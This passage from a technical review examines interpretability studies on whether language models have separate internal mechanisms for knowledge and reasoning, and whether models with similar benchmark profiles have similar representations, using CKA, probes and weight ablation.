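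This is strong evidence that a model can lose a logical ability and keep its factual knowledge, but weaker evidence about where the reasoning happens. Both interventions leave all the earlier layers unchanged, and a probe at around these layers can already detect whether an argument is valid. The directions may therefore carry the result to later layers after other parts of the model have computed it. One or two directions seem too few to encode a reasoning procedure, but they are enough to encode "valid" or "invalid". In Gemma, activations along the logic directions also clustered by the form of the argument, so the directions may encode more than validity.

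In the last layer that Kean and Boix-Adsera tested in Qwen, the logic directions apparently just controlled which digit the model printed. The model gave its verdicts as "1" or "2". Removing the directions reduced MMLU accuracy to zero when the answer options had those labels, but had no effect when the labels were A and B.

Even in the middle layers, the directions don't amount to a general reasoning ability, since the models could still multiply without them. On PrOntoQA, where a model must follow chains of rules about invented categories, accuracy fell both when the researchers removed the logic directions and when they kept only those directions. Longer deductions seem to need these directions along with other information.

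### A direct test of recall and reasoning

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, tried to separate recall from reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They tested recall with questions about facts, such as the capital of France. Their reasoning questions included puzzles in which the model is given a few Chickasaw sentences with English translations and must infer the grammar to translate new ones. They identified the layers, attention heads and neurons that behaved differently on the two kinds of question, then disabled them.

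| Parts disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall parts | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning parts | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts | −2% | −2% |

Separate mechanisms would produce this pattern. However, there were only 30 questions of each kind, so a 15% drop is four or five questions. The two kinds of question also differ in much more than the need to reason. A Chickasaw puzzle is long, contains an unfamiliar language and requires a translation, while a question about a capital is short and plain. Fartale and colleagues found that 74% of the attention heads distinguished the two kinds, and differences in length and format could easily account for many of those heads. Other reasoning questions hardly required reasoning. In one, the model is told that Paris is in France and France is in Europe, and has to name the continent Paris is in. Most models could answer that from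 memory.

Fartale and colleagues also claim that early and middle layers support recall while deeper layers support reasoning, but their list of consistently specialised layers doesn't show this. The reasoning layers are 1, 2 and 18 out of 28, and the recall layers range from 3 to 25. In their abstract, they report the pattern in three model families, but they describe experiments on only one model and leave Llama and Mistral for future work. At most, their results justify running a larger study.

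### Can a probe tell knowledge from reasoning?

The main negative result comes from a study that only recorded activations. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, used 16 subjects from MMLU and five models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. They labelled eight subjects "knowledge", including anatomy, world history and professional law, and eight "reasoning", including abstract algebra, formal logic and statistics. For each model, they looked for the layer and type of component where the two groups differed most, using

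R = (distance between the group means)² / (variance of group 1 + variance of group 2)

If the means are 2 apart and each group has a variance of 8, R is 4/16, or 0.25. They trained a probe at the place with the highest R to predict the label.

They tested the probe only on subjects it hadn't seen in training, and a control shows why this matters. They divided the same subjects alphabetically, a grouping that shouldn't correspond to anything inside the model. A probe trained and tested on questions from all 16 subjects still had a macro-F1 score of 0.80 in OLMo 3 7B, presumably because it had learned to recognise each subject and remember its group. (Guessing between two equally common labels scores about 0.5, and perfect prediction scores 1.) On unseen subjects, the score was 0.57, which was not significantly better than chance.

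With the knowledge and reasoning labels, probes scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on unseen subjects in all five models. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad compared these scores with those from all 12,870 ways to divide 16 subjects into two groups of eight, and the division into knowledge and reasoning did better than nearly all of them. The activations therefore contain information that distinguishes the two groups.

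A classifier that saw only the frequencies of short letter sequences in the prompt text scored 0.755. Probes on the activations, reduced to the same number of dimensions for a fair comparison, scored only 0.017 to 0.070 higher, and none of these differences was statistically significant (p = 0.18 to 0.44). When the researchers removed the part of the activations that the text could predict, the probes' scores fell to between 0.61 and 0.70, and none met their threshold of p < 0.01.

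The best layer to look in also changed with the set of tasks. In Gemma 4 31B, it was layer 23 for the MMLU subjects, layer 12 for subjects from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and layer 14 for a mixture of benchmarks. In Qwen 3.5 27B, the corresponding layers were 1, 11 and 5. No model had the same best layer for all three sets. The best layer would probably have varied less if knowledge or reasoning had a stable mechanism confined to one layer.

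Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad also followed two models through training, to see whether the groups moved apart as the models improved. They measured R in the residual stream, averaged over layers:

| Model | Checkpoints | Knowledge accuracy | Reasoning accuracy | Average R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 7 | 28% to 59% | 28% to 46% | 0.275 to 0.156 |
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 11 | 26% to 62% | 25% to 43% | 0.252 to 0.323 |

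Both models improved, but the groups moved closer together in OLMo and further apart in Apertus, and neither change was steady. These are single training runs that cover different stages of training, so they are weak evidence about models in general. Still, OLMo shows that a model can get better at both kinds of question without a growing separation between them.

The study could reliably detect only a very large difference between knowledge and reasoning, so it can't rule out a moderate one. To test its sensitivity, the researchers added artificial differences to OLMo's activations and ran the text-adjusted probe again. The probe missed all ten differences of up to 2 standard deviations and found only five of ten at 4 standard deviations.

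Comparing activations with text is also a demanding test. If a model used one mechanism for algebra and another for history, the wording of a question would predict the mechanism almost perfectly, and the activations would add little. The result is therefore only weak evidence against separate mechanisms, though it does show that probe accuracy is poor evidence for them.

### When the answer becomes readable

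Wang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of benchmark without changing the model. They tested whether a probe could predict the correct option from the model's activations just before it began its answer. The table shows how far the best probe for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct beat always choosing the most common answer.

| Benchmark | Type | Advantage of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Knowledge | 69 points |
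| BioMixQA | Knowledge | 22 |
| LogiQA | Reasoning | 18 |
| MathQA | Reasoning | 11 |

In Llama and OLMo models, the probe barely beat the same strategy on the two reasoning benchmarks. Using the same prompt template for both groups didn't remove the contrast. But in Qwen, BioMixQA is much closer to LogiQA than to SciQ, so the contrast there depends heavily on one benchmark.

The contrast doesn't have to involve different mechanisms either. A model may be able to recall a fact before it writes anything, but need several written steps to solve a mathematics problem. The probe reads the activations before the model writes those steps, so it would do worse on mathematics even if the same parts of the model handled both tasks. It would also do worse if the model couldn't solve the problem at all. Wang and colleagues make no causal claim, and they say the wording of the answer options may also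 have an influence.

They also measured the share of activations close to zero in the lowest layers across 24 benchmarks. This share did not differ significantly between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, and adding "Answer:" to the end of every prompt substantially changed the benchmarks' ranking on this measure.

### Why the results differ

The studies that found separate parts and those that didn't mostly compared different things:

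| Study | What it compared | Type of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Language and three kinds of reasoning | Disabling neurons | Largely separate top neurons |
| Kisako and colleagues | Language and arithmetic | Testing one task's circuit on another | Largely separate circuits |
| Kean and Boix-Adsera | One-step logic and other abilities | Removing or keeping directions | Logic lost, factual knowledge spared |
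| Fartale and colleagues | Recall and reasoning | Disabling several kinds of parts | Separate effects on 60 questions |
| Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad | Knowledge and reasoning subjects | Probes | No significant advantage over text |
| Wang and colleagues | Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks | Probes and activation statistics | Some differences, causes unclear |

The best evidence for separate parts concerns narrow skills, while the studies of knowledge and reasoning as broad categories are either small or didn't intervene in the model. A model could have separate neurons for grammar, arithmetic and physical prediction without having separate mechanisms for knowledge and reasoning in general.

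The choice of prompts also affects how separate knowledge and reasoning appear. A probe trained on history and algebra questions can use any difference between them, including vocabulary, length and mathematical symbols, so it may appear to detect a reasoning mechanism when it has detected only the topic. Minimal pairs avoid this problem because both prompts have the same topic. However, they also hide any mechanism that works the same way on both prompts, which can make two domains look more separate than they are.

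Probes can also miss real divisions. Suppose a model used different neurons for every MMLU subject. Its activations for anatomy might differ as much from its activations for law as from those for algebra, so no single direction would separate knowledge subjects from reasoning subjects. Yet disabling the algebra neurons would not affect the model's performance on anatomy or law.

Layers are probably the wrong unit for this question. In Han and colleagues' models, the neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, and only the language neurons were also common in early ones. A statistic that summarises a whole layer would therefore mix the domains. This could help explain why the best layer for a probe varied so much, and why Fartale and colleagues' lists of specialised layers show no clear pattern.

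Finally, the benchmark labels are rough. MMLU's astronomy questions are labeled as knowledge and its conceptual physics questions as reasoning, but both subjects contain questions of each kind. Suppose 70% of the questions in the knowledge group and 30% of those in the reasoning group mainly require recall. A perfect detector of recall would then agree with the group labels on only 70% of questions and score 0.70, below the text classifier's 0.755. A real difference between recall and reasoning could easily go undetected in such a comparison.

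### What this means for benchmark factors

A factor named "reasoning" probably doesn't correspond to one mechanism. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic, logic and code share many of their top neurons with each other, but far fewer with physical and social reasoning. This makes Ruan and colleagues' "reasoning capability", which combines mathematics and programming, more likely to match a set of neurons than Burnell and colleagues' "reasoning" factor, which groups GSM8K with tests of misconceptions and social bias. Even formal reasoning may involve more than one mechanism, since Kean and Boix-Adsera could remove a model's ability to judge arguments without harming its multiplication.

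A "knowledge" factor has even less support. None of these studies tested whether a model uses the same parts to retrieve medical, legal and historical facts. Even if models used different parts for each subject, scores on all three could still rise together as models are scaled up.

Knowledge and reasoning scores can also follow different patterns without separate mechanisms. Wang and colleagues tested 16 models with and without a prompt to reason step by step. The prompt raised the average reasoning score in 14 models but the average knowledge score in only 9. Within a model family, knowledge scores also increased more reliably with size than reasoning scores did. Such differences could contribute to two factors, but they may only mean that written steps are more useful for questions that take several steps.

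A better test would use matched questions that vary the need for recall and the need for inference separately. These examples are invented:

| Question | Effect of disabling retrieval parts | Effect of disabling inference parts |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is Nairobi in? | Accuracy falls | No change |
| Amina lives in Nairobi and Kofi lives in Accra. Do they live in the same country? | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
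| Zorvik is in Plen and Tarn is in Oske. Amina lives in Zorvik and Kofi lives in Tarn. Do they live in the same country? | No change | Accuracy falls |

The last two columns show the expected results if retrieval and inference use separate parts of the model. Many benchmark questions resemble the one in the middle row, where damage to either set of parts would lower the score. Even if the two mechanisms were completely separate, a factor computed from scores on such questions would reflect both.

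## Do models with similar benchmark profiles have similar internals?

Researchers don't yet know. Most language models arrange their activations in somewhat similar ways, but few studies have checked whether models with similar benchmark scores are more alike in this respect. The usual measures of this similarity can also be high for models that give different answers and low for models that give the same ones.

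Comparing the internals of models with similar benchmark profiles could connect a factor, which describes many models, to the workings of a single model. Suppose models A and B have similar scores on a mathematics factor, and model C scores much lower. If A's and B's activations on mathematics problems resemble each other more than they resemble C's, the factor may have an internal counterpart, and researchers can look for the parts of the models responsible. Otherwise, A and B may reach similar scores in different ways. Han and colleagues found that patterns of neuron overlap between tasks agreed across six models, but that doesn't show whether models with closer scores have more similar internals.

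### Centred kernel alignment

Researchers can't simply compare two models neuron by neuron, because the seventh neuron in one has no particular relation to the seventh in the other. Instead, they give both models the same inputs and compare how each model arranges them. The usual measure of this representational similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, use the linear version:

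CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X has a row for each input and a column for each activation in the first model, with each column's mean subtracted. Y is the same for the second model. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 0 if no activation in one model correlates with any in the other, and 1 if the two models' activations are identical apart from rotation and overall size.

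In this invented example, three models answer four yes-or-no questions. The first activation tracks the question's subject, and the second determines the answer (1 for yes, −1 for no). Model 3 has a third activation that tracks the question's formatting and doesn't affect the answer.

| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, first | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 6) |
| Arithmetic, second | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | (3, −1, −6) |
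| Geography, first | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1, −6) |
| Geography, second | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1, 6) |

For models 1 and 2, XᵀX and YᵀY each have 36 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the only non-zero entry in YᵀX is 36. Their CKA is therefore 36²/(36² + 4²), or 0.99, even though they disagree on both geography questions. Models 1 and 3 always give the same answer in the same way, but their CKA is only 0.24 because formatting accounts for most of the variation in model 3.

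CKA also doesn't depend on which neurons carry the information. If we swapped the two activations in model 1, its CKA with the original would still be 1. CKA doesn't depend on what later layers do with the activations either.

### Similarity by chance

Larger models can look more alike simply because they are larger, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, demonstrate. One reason is width, the number of activations in a layer. If two unrelated models each spread their activations evenly over d directions, their CKA on n inputs would be about d/(n + d). With 4,000 directions and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.8. (Real activations are less evenly spread, so the baseline is usually lower.)

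Depth also raises the scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest result. Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs that could produce a high score, and two 32-layer models have 1,024.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling one model's inputs, which pairs its activations for one text with the other model's activations for a different text. They repeat the whole search over layers many times to see how high the score can get by chance. If the real score is 0.60 and the threshold from shuffling is 0.50, the corrected score is (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.20.

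A measure based on nearest neighbours needs much less correction. For each input, researchers list the k inputs with the most similar activations in each model, then compute the share of inputs that appear in both lists. With 10 neighbours and 1,001 inputs, unrelated models would share only 1% of these neighbours on average.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It argues that the more tasks a model can do, the fewer representations would suit all of them, so the representations of more capable models can differ less.

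"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on more tasks had more similar nearest neighbours for the same images. It also compared how vision models represented photographs with how language models represented the matching Wikipedia captions. Language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of the vision models. Language models whose representations were more similar to those of DINOv2, one of the vision models, also did better on HellaSwag and GSM8K.

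That last result links internals to benchmark scores, but it doesn't show that language models with the same scores have similar internals. Bigger models tend to do better on both benchmarks, so scale could explain much of the link. Two models could also be equally similar to DINOv2 but in different ways.

When Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to comparisons between vision and language models, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for CKA and other measures that use all the distances between inputs, but it remained for measures that compare nearest neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them.

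*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixed up two differences. Nearest-neighbour measures compare only nearby inputs, and they also ignore exact distances. To get a measure that ignores exact distances but isn't local, the researchers connected all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also generally grew with model capacity after correction, but the growth weakened as they required the lengths of the shared links to match more closely. So models seem to converge on which inputs belong together, both nearby and across the whole set.

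### Language models compared with one another

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 language models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Half were older models such as BERT, which read a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next token. For each model, Wu and Khosla measured the distance between its representations of every pair of sentences. They then computed the rank correlation between two models' lists of distances. This method is called representational similarity analysis (RSA).

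On ordinary web text, the average correlation was about 0.53. For pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest 0.5%, it fell to about 0.10. Some fall is expected, since distances between close neighbours vary little and small differences between models can easily change their order. The result doesn't contradict Gröger and colleagues, who studied whether similarity grows with capability and counted shared neighbours without ranking their distances.

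Wu and Khosla also changed the sentences given to one of the two models. Changes such as replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" with "A person is riding the bicycle" reduced the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. Replacing "The president advised the doctor" with "The doctor advised the president" hardly affected it. The measured agreement therefore depends very little on whether the models represent who advised whom, which a reading test might well cover. Even shuffled lists of made-up words produced a correlation of 0.31, so a good part of the similarity requires no understanding of the text.

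Wu and Khosla didn't compare the models' benchmark scores. Usama and Chang came closer by sorting benchmark problems according to how many models solved them. They tested 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and two larger ones with 70 and 72 billion, on 800 problems from GSM8K, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and the hard set of ARC. They measured CKA at the last token of the problem, before the models wrote an answer. The table gives averages over the 91 pairs among the 14 smaller models.

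| Problems | CKA |
|---|---|
| All benchmarks, solved by at most 4 of the 14 models | 0.897 |
| All benchmarks, solved by at least 10 | 0.830 |
| GSM8K, harder problems | 0.76 |
| GSM8K, easier problems | 0.89 |
| Both models in a pair wrong | 0.959 |
| Both models in a pair right | 0.897 |

Overall, the models' activations were slightly more alike on problems they failed than on problems they solved, the opposite of what we would expect if similar activations reflected shared ability. GSM8K was the exception, perhaps because arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. Usama and Chang acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result. A mathematics factor may still be a better place to look for a shared mechanism than a common-sense factor.

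The absolute CKA values are harder to interpret. Usama and Chang report 0.864 for untrained models with random weights. For trained models, they report 0.612 in one comparison and between 0.83 and 0.90 in others, and they don't reconcile these figures. They also report 0.917 for deep layers but 0.274 for the layers after the point where a probe can first predict whether the answer will be right. Their claim that training makes models less alike is therefore doubtful. But untrained models can solve these problems only by luck, so a CKA of 0.86 isn't evidence of shared ability.

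Usama and Chang also tested whether the models use the information they share. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether its answer would be right, then applied it to another model. The probe was 66% accurate, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions changed 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, depending on the choice of problems. They conclude that the models mostly don't use the shared information. But a model can get an answer right without using any internal signal that it is right, so this result is weak evidence about whether two models solve problems the same way.

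### Family and release date

In the 2026 version of *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues tried to explain why some models are more alike than others. They ran about 7,700 artificial sentences through 43 models, varying 12 features of the sentences, such as the type of relative clause and the frequency of certain words. The models came from 10 families, had 100 million to 14 billion parameters, and included some that aren't transformers.

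For each layer, Jalouzot and colleagues trained a formula that uses the features in which two sentences differ to predict the distance between the sentences' activations. They then scrambled one feature at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. The 12 results, one for each feature, make up the layer's "linguistic signature". Two models are similar in this sense if the same features matter at corresponding depths.

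Release date best predicted how similar two models' signatures were, followed by family. Parameter count, amount of training text and number of layers mattered less, and architecture type hardly mattered. In one comparison, a middle layer of Pythia-6.9B had a signature much closer to Mamba-790M's than to Qwen3-4B's. Pythia-6.9B and Qwen3-4B are both transformers, while Mamba-790M isn't and is about a ninth of Pythia-6.9B's size.

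Jalouzot and colleagues treat release date as a stand-in for changes in architecture and training methods that happened around the same time. The artificial sentences test only a small part of grammar. Still, the result complicates comparisons between internals and benchmark scores. Newer models tend to score higher, so models with similar scores might have similar internals only because they come from the same period.

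### Latent Performance Profiling

Models can also have nearly the same benchmark score but very different general internal statistics. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) used 100 general prompts to measure three such statistics in eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. It is 0 if the model gives one token all the probability and, after scaling, 1 if every token is equally likely. The other two statistics, the participation ratio and effective rank, measure how many directions the activations make use of. The participation ratio is

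PR = (Σλᵢ)² / (K Σλᵢ²)

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i and K is the number of directions. If four directions have variances of 7, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 100/(4 × 52), or 0.48. If the variances are equal, it is 1. Effective rank replaces the squares with an entropy formula and gives 0.64 for the first case.

Llama-3B and Llama-8B were only 0.2 points apart on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but Llama-3B had higher entropy and used more directions. Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B scored about the same on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but Qwen-3B used far fewer directions. Chakraborty and colleagues infer that models with similar scores have different internal strategies.

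But models with similar scores on one benchmark can still have different profiles. Qwen-3B scored 64.7% on IFEval and Mistral-7B scored 55.0%, so these two models' benchmark profiles differ as well as their internals. The number of directions measures only how widely the activations spread, not what the model computes with them. In the invented example, the formatting activation would change model 3's participation ratio without changing its answers.

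The statistics may therefore not capture skill at all. Only one of their nine correlations with benchmark scores was statistically significant, even without adjusting for multiple tests. Entropy had a correlation of −0.80 with TruthfulQA accuracy, but entropy also fell steadily as model size increased, and controlling for size weakened the correlation to −0.29.

Chakraborty and colleagues also designed two tasks to match the statistics. Models with lower entropy did better on a task that involves resolving ambiguous phrases (correlation −0.79). But the task has only 20 distinct items, and the correlation ranged from −0.44 to −0.87 depending on the length of the prompts used to measure entropy. Models that used fewer directions did better on a task that involves continuing a pattern of symbols (also −0.79), but the scoring ignores the order of the symbols, so a model could get full marks for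 a wrong continuation. With only eight models, both results are only suggestive.

### Similar mistakes

Researchers can measure how similar two models' errors are by comparing their answers, without examining their internals. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they would match on 68%. If they match on 84%, their agreement beyond chance is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

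In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a version of this measure that also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Two models can have the same score on every benchmark and fail on different questions, so comparing which questions they miss adds information that a benchmark profile lacks. Shared mistakes are a reason to look for a shared mechanism, but they could also come from errors in the answer key or misconceptions common in training text.

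### Matching single neurons

Earlier work looked for the same neurons in different models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in the random starting point of their training. They correlated the activations of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons had a consistent match in the other models.

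Similar benchmark scores evidently don't require matching neurons, since models trained in the same way on the same text should score similarly even when their neurons differ. The models might still share a mechanism but spread it over different combinations of neurons. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) can compare models despite that difference, but it can't show that their mechanism is the same.

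### Geometry, mechanism and ability

Similar geometry, similar mechanism and similar ability are separate claims, and each requires its own evidence:

| Claim about two models | Evidence for it | How it could be true without the others |
|---|---|---|
| They arrange inputs similarly | CKA, RSA or shared neighbours, corrected for chance | Both separate arithmetic from geography but give different answers |
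| They use the same mechanism | Matching effects when researchers alter corresponding parts | Both add digit by digit, but one often makes mistakes when carrying |
| They have the same ability | Similar scores, preferably on new questions | One has memorised sums and the other calculates them |

Huh and colleagues' evidence is mainly about the geometry of models' representations and how it relates to performance. If their hypothesis is true, a shared mechanism is more plausible, but the correlation between representational similarity and scores doesn't establish one.

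### What a fair test would control for

Four of Usama and Chang's models have 7 billion parameters and come from different families. InternLM-2.5 solved 70.6% of the problems, Mistral 63.1%, Qwen-2.5 49.4% and OLMo-2 27.9%. If models with similar ability have similar internals, InternLM's activations should resemble Mistral's more than OLMo's. An average over all 91 pairs of models can't show whether they do. A proper test would need many such groups and scores on several factors, since models with the same overall accuracy can have different strengths.

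To control for scale, researchers would need to match models on both training compute and parameter count, and correct the similarity measure for differences in width and depth.

Models in the same family share an architecture, a tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) and usually much of their training data, so the main comparison should be between models from different families. Otherwise, a method that predicts scores from a vector for each model might succeed only by identifying each model's family.

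Shared training data is the hardest influence to remove. Usama and Chang cite a study by Li, Vu and colleagues in which overlap in training data and tasks made models' representations more similar. Developers often don't publish their training data, and some models from different families have learned from the outputs of the same larger model. Researchers could avoid this problem by training small models themselves and varying the overlap.

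Comparing 14 models gives 91 pairs, but each model appears in 13 of them, so the pairs aren't independent. One solution is to repeatedly shuffle the benchmark profiles among models of similar size and date, and check how often the shuffled profiles fit the internal similarities as well as the real ones do.

Finally, the similarity should appear on inputs that test the factor. For example, models with close scores on a mathematics factor should have especially similar internals on mathematics problems, but be no more similar than other models on reading passages. If they were equally similar on both, the cause would more likely be something general, such as a shared training method, than a mechanism for mathematics.

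## Do the two descriptions match when compared directly?

Apparently no study has directly compared benchmark factors with internal mechanisms. Two studies come fairly close. One disables the weights linked to a named ability and measures which benchmark scores fall, and the other checks whether benchmarks with the same label produce similar activations. But neither uses the variation in scores across models, which defines a capability factor.

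### Benchmark Profiling

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, began with ten abilities adapted from a theory of human intelligence. The abilities include quantitative reasoning, deductive reasoning, long-term knowledge recall and understanding semantic relationships, such as who manages whom in a company. For each ability, they had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, write 2,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. In one question about common sense, Tom leaves his ice cream in the sun on a hot day, and the task is to choose what happens to it.

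They then scored every weight for its importance to each ability:

importance = |gradient of the loss × weight|

Multiplying a weight by its gradient estimates how much the loss on an ability's questions would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 gets a score of 0.01. The researchers obtained the gradients by fine-tuning the model on the questions, then discarded the fine-tuned copy. In the original model, they set the highest-scoring 1.024% of feed-forward weights for one ability to zero, which is about 58 million weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They repeated this for each of the ten abilities and tested the ten damaged models on ten benchmarks.

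The researchers left the attention weights alone because models that lost them too could lapse into endless repeated sums. Removing the top 1.024% of all weights for quantitative reasoning cut accuracy on GSM8K from 77% to 9%. When the researchers removed only feed-forward weights, accuracy fell to 74% and the model still wrote fluently, though its answers could be wrong. Asked how long a woman walks in five working days if she walks five minutes in each of eight hours a day, one damaged model answered 12,000 minutes instead of 200.

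### The Ability Impact Score

Kim and colleagues measure the damage with an Ability Impact Score:

score = (original accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy)

A score of 0 means removing the weights made no difference, and 1 means accuracy fell to the level of guessing. If accuracy fell from 65% to 61% on a four-option test, where guessing gives 25%, the score would be 4/40, or 0.10. A negative score means the model did better without the weights.

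For GSM8K, where the chance of guessing the answer is taken as zero, removing the weights for quantitative reasoning lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 74.22%. The score should therefore be 3.08/77.3, or 0.040, but the paper's full table of scores gives 0.060. The mismatch is larger for Natural Questions, a test of factual questions without answer options, where the reported accuracies imply 0.24 and the table gives 0.070. On each benchmark, both the accuracies and the table show more damage from removing the weights for contextual recall (remembering details from a passage) than from removing those for quantitative reasoning. The order of the scores may therefore be more reliable than their size.

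These are the published scores for four of the benchmarks. LogiQA tests logical reasoning, while HumanEval and MBPP test programming.

| Ability removed | GSM8K | LogiQA | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term knowledge recall | 0.091 | −0.010 | 0.266 | 0.109 |
| Semantic relationships | 0.087 | −0.007 | 0.328 | 0.122 |
| Analogical reasoning | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.101 | 0.109 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.047 | 0.092 |
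| Contextual recall | 0.072 | 0.021 | 0.149 | 0.092 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | −0.003 | 0.227 | 0.112 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.060 | 0.006 | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Common sense and causes | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.273 | 0.122 |
| Inductive reasoning | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.168 | 0.132 |
| Temporal reasoning | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.243 | 0.122 |

GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems, depended most on knowledge recall and semantic relationships, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. The gap between knowledge recall and quantitative reasoning was only about 2 points of accuracy, which is weak evidence that the test relies more on remembered facts than on arithmetic. If two damaged models disagreed on 15% of 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 1.2 points, and with ten abilities to compare, one could easily rank first by luck.

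Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities and that benchmarks with similar labels can draw on different ones. They also conclude that irrelevant abilities can lower performance, since removing knowledge recall improved results on LogiQA. They report an improvement of 1 to 2 points, but a score of −0.010 corresponds to at most 0.75 points on a four-option test.

### Validation and replication

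Ten volunteers, all postgraduate students or early-career researchers, validated the questions by each examining 50 and choosing the ability that every question tested. They picked the intended ability 92.2% of the time, ranging from 74% for the worst ability to 100% for the best. This is good evidence that the questions look like tests of the right abilities, but it doesn't show that the weights important for answering them are specific to those abilities.

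The replication on two other models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, is weaker than it seems. Kim and colleagues compared the models' profiles on each benchmark using Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical profiles and 0 for profiles with nothing in common. They took values above 0.5 as a sign of broad agreement. The values ranged from 0.53 to 0.89 and averaged 0.64.

But unrelated profiles can score well above 0.5. If the ten abilities score 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 in one model and the reverse in another, the two rankings are opposite, yet the similarity of the profiles is 0.64. If the second model had the same ten scores in random order, the similarity would average 0.80. Real profiles aren't so evenly spaced, so neither figure is an exact baseline, but the reported average is not evidence that the profiles replicate.

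### Are the damaged abilities the right ones?

Because the researchers chose the abilities in advance, they can't use the method to find an ability missing from their list. They could also count one mechanism as two. If quantitative and deductive reasoning both depended on the same weights, removing those weights would produce two similar scores, with no sign that the scores had a common source.

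All 20,000 generated questions have four options and come from the same model, so some of the weights that matter for answering them may handle multiple-choice questions in general. The questions on quantitative reasoning are also word problems, which a model must read before it can calculate. Christ and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by leaving unchanged the weights that also mattered for other text, but Kim and colleagues removed the highest-ranking weights for each ability.

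They also report no comparison with removing the same number of random weights, which matters because some benchmarks may be more fragile than others. One wrong symbol can make a program fail, while a less accurate model may still choose the right option in a multiple-choice test. Scores on the MBPP programming benchmark fall by 9% to 13% whichever ability is removed. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign that programming needs a broad set of skills, but almost any damage might have the same effect. In their full table, about three quarters of the variation is between benchmarks, regardless of the ability removed.

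A more direct test would evaluate every damaged model on all ten sets of questions. If the method isolates abilities, removing the weights for deductive reasoning should lower scores on the deductive questions more than on the other nine sets.

*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) gives another reason to be cautious about matching named skills to parts of a model. It mapped cognitive skills and datasets onto groups of model components, but fine-tuning the group that matched a skill worked about as well as fine-tuning randomly chosen components. That could happen if skills were spread widely through the model, or if many different components could learn the same task.

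### RepBench

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *RepBench*, started from benchmarks instead of abilities. They collected what 13,427 benchmark papers claimed to measure, grouped the claims into 182 categories, and found text from at least two public benchmarks for 94 of the categories. They then ran the text through 12 models and averaged the last-token activations for each benchmark to get its direction. To get a category's direction, they averaged the directions of its benchmarks with equal weight.

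Their matching test used the 16 categories with at least six benchmarks. They split each category's benchmarks into two pools and computed a direction from each pool. They then checked whether a category's direction from one pool was closer to its own direction from the other pool than to the direction of any of the other 15 categories. Guessing would succeed 1 time in 16, or 6.3%.

| Benchmarks in each pool | Correct matches |
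|---|---|
| One | 20.6% |
| Two | 29.0% |
| Three | 33.9% |

These are averages over 300 random divisions and all 12 models, and matching improved for every model as the pools grew. This makes sense, since averaging reduces the effect of features specific to one benchmark, such as its layout. But even with three benchmarks in each pool, about two thirds of the matches were wrong.

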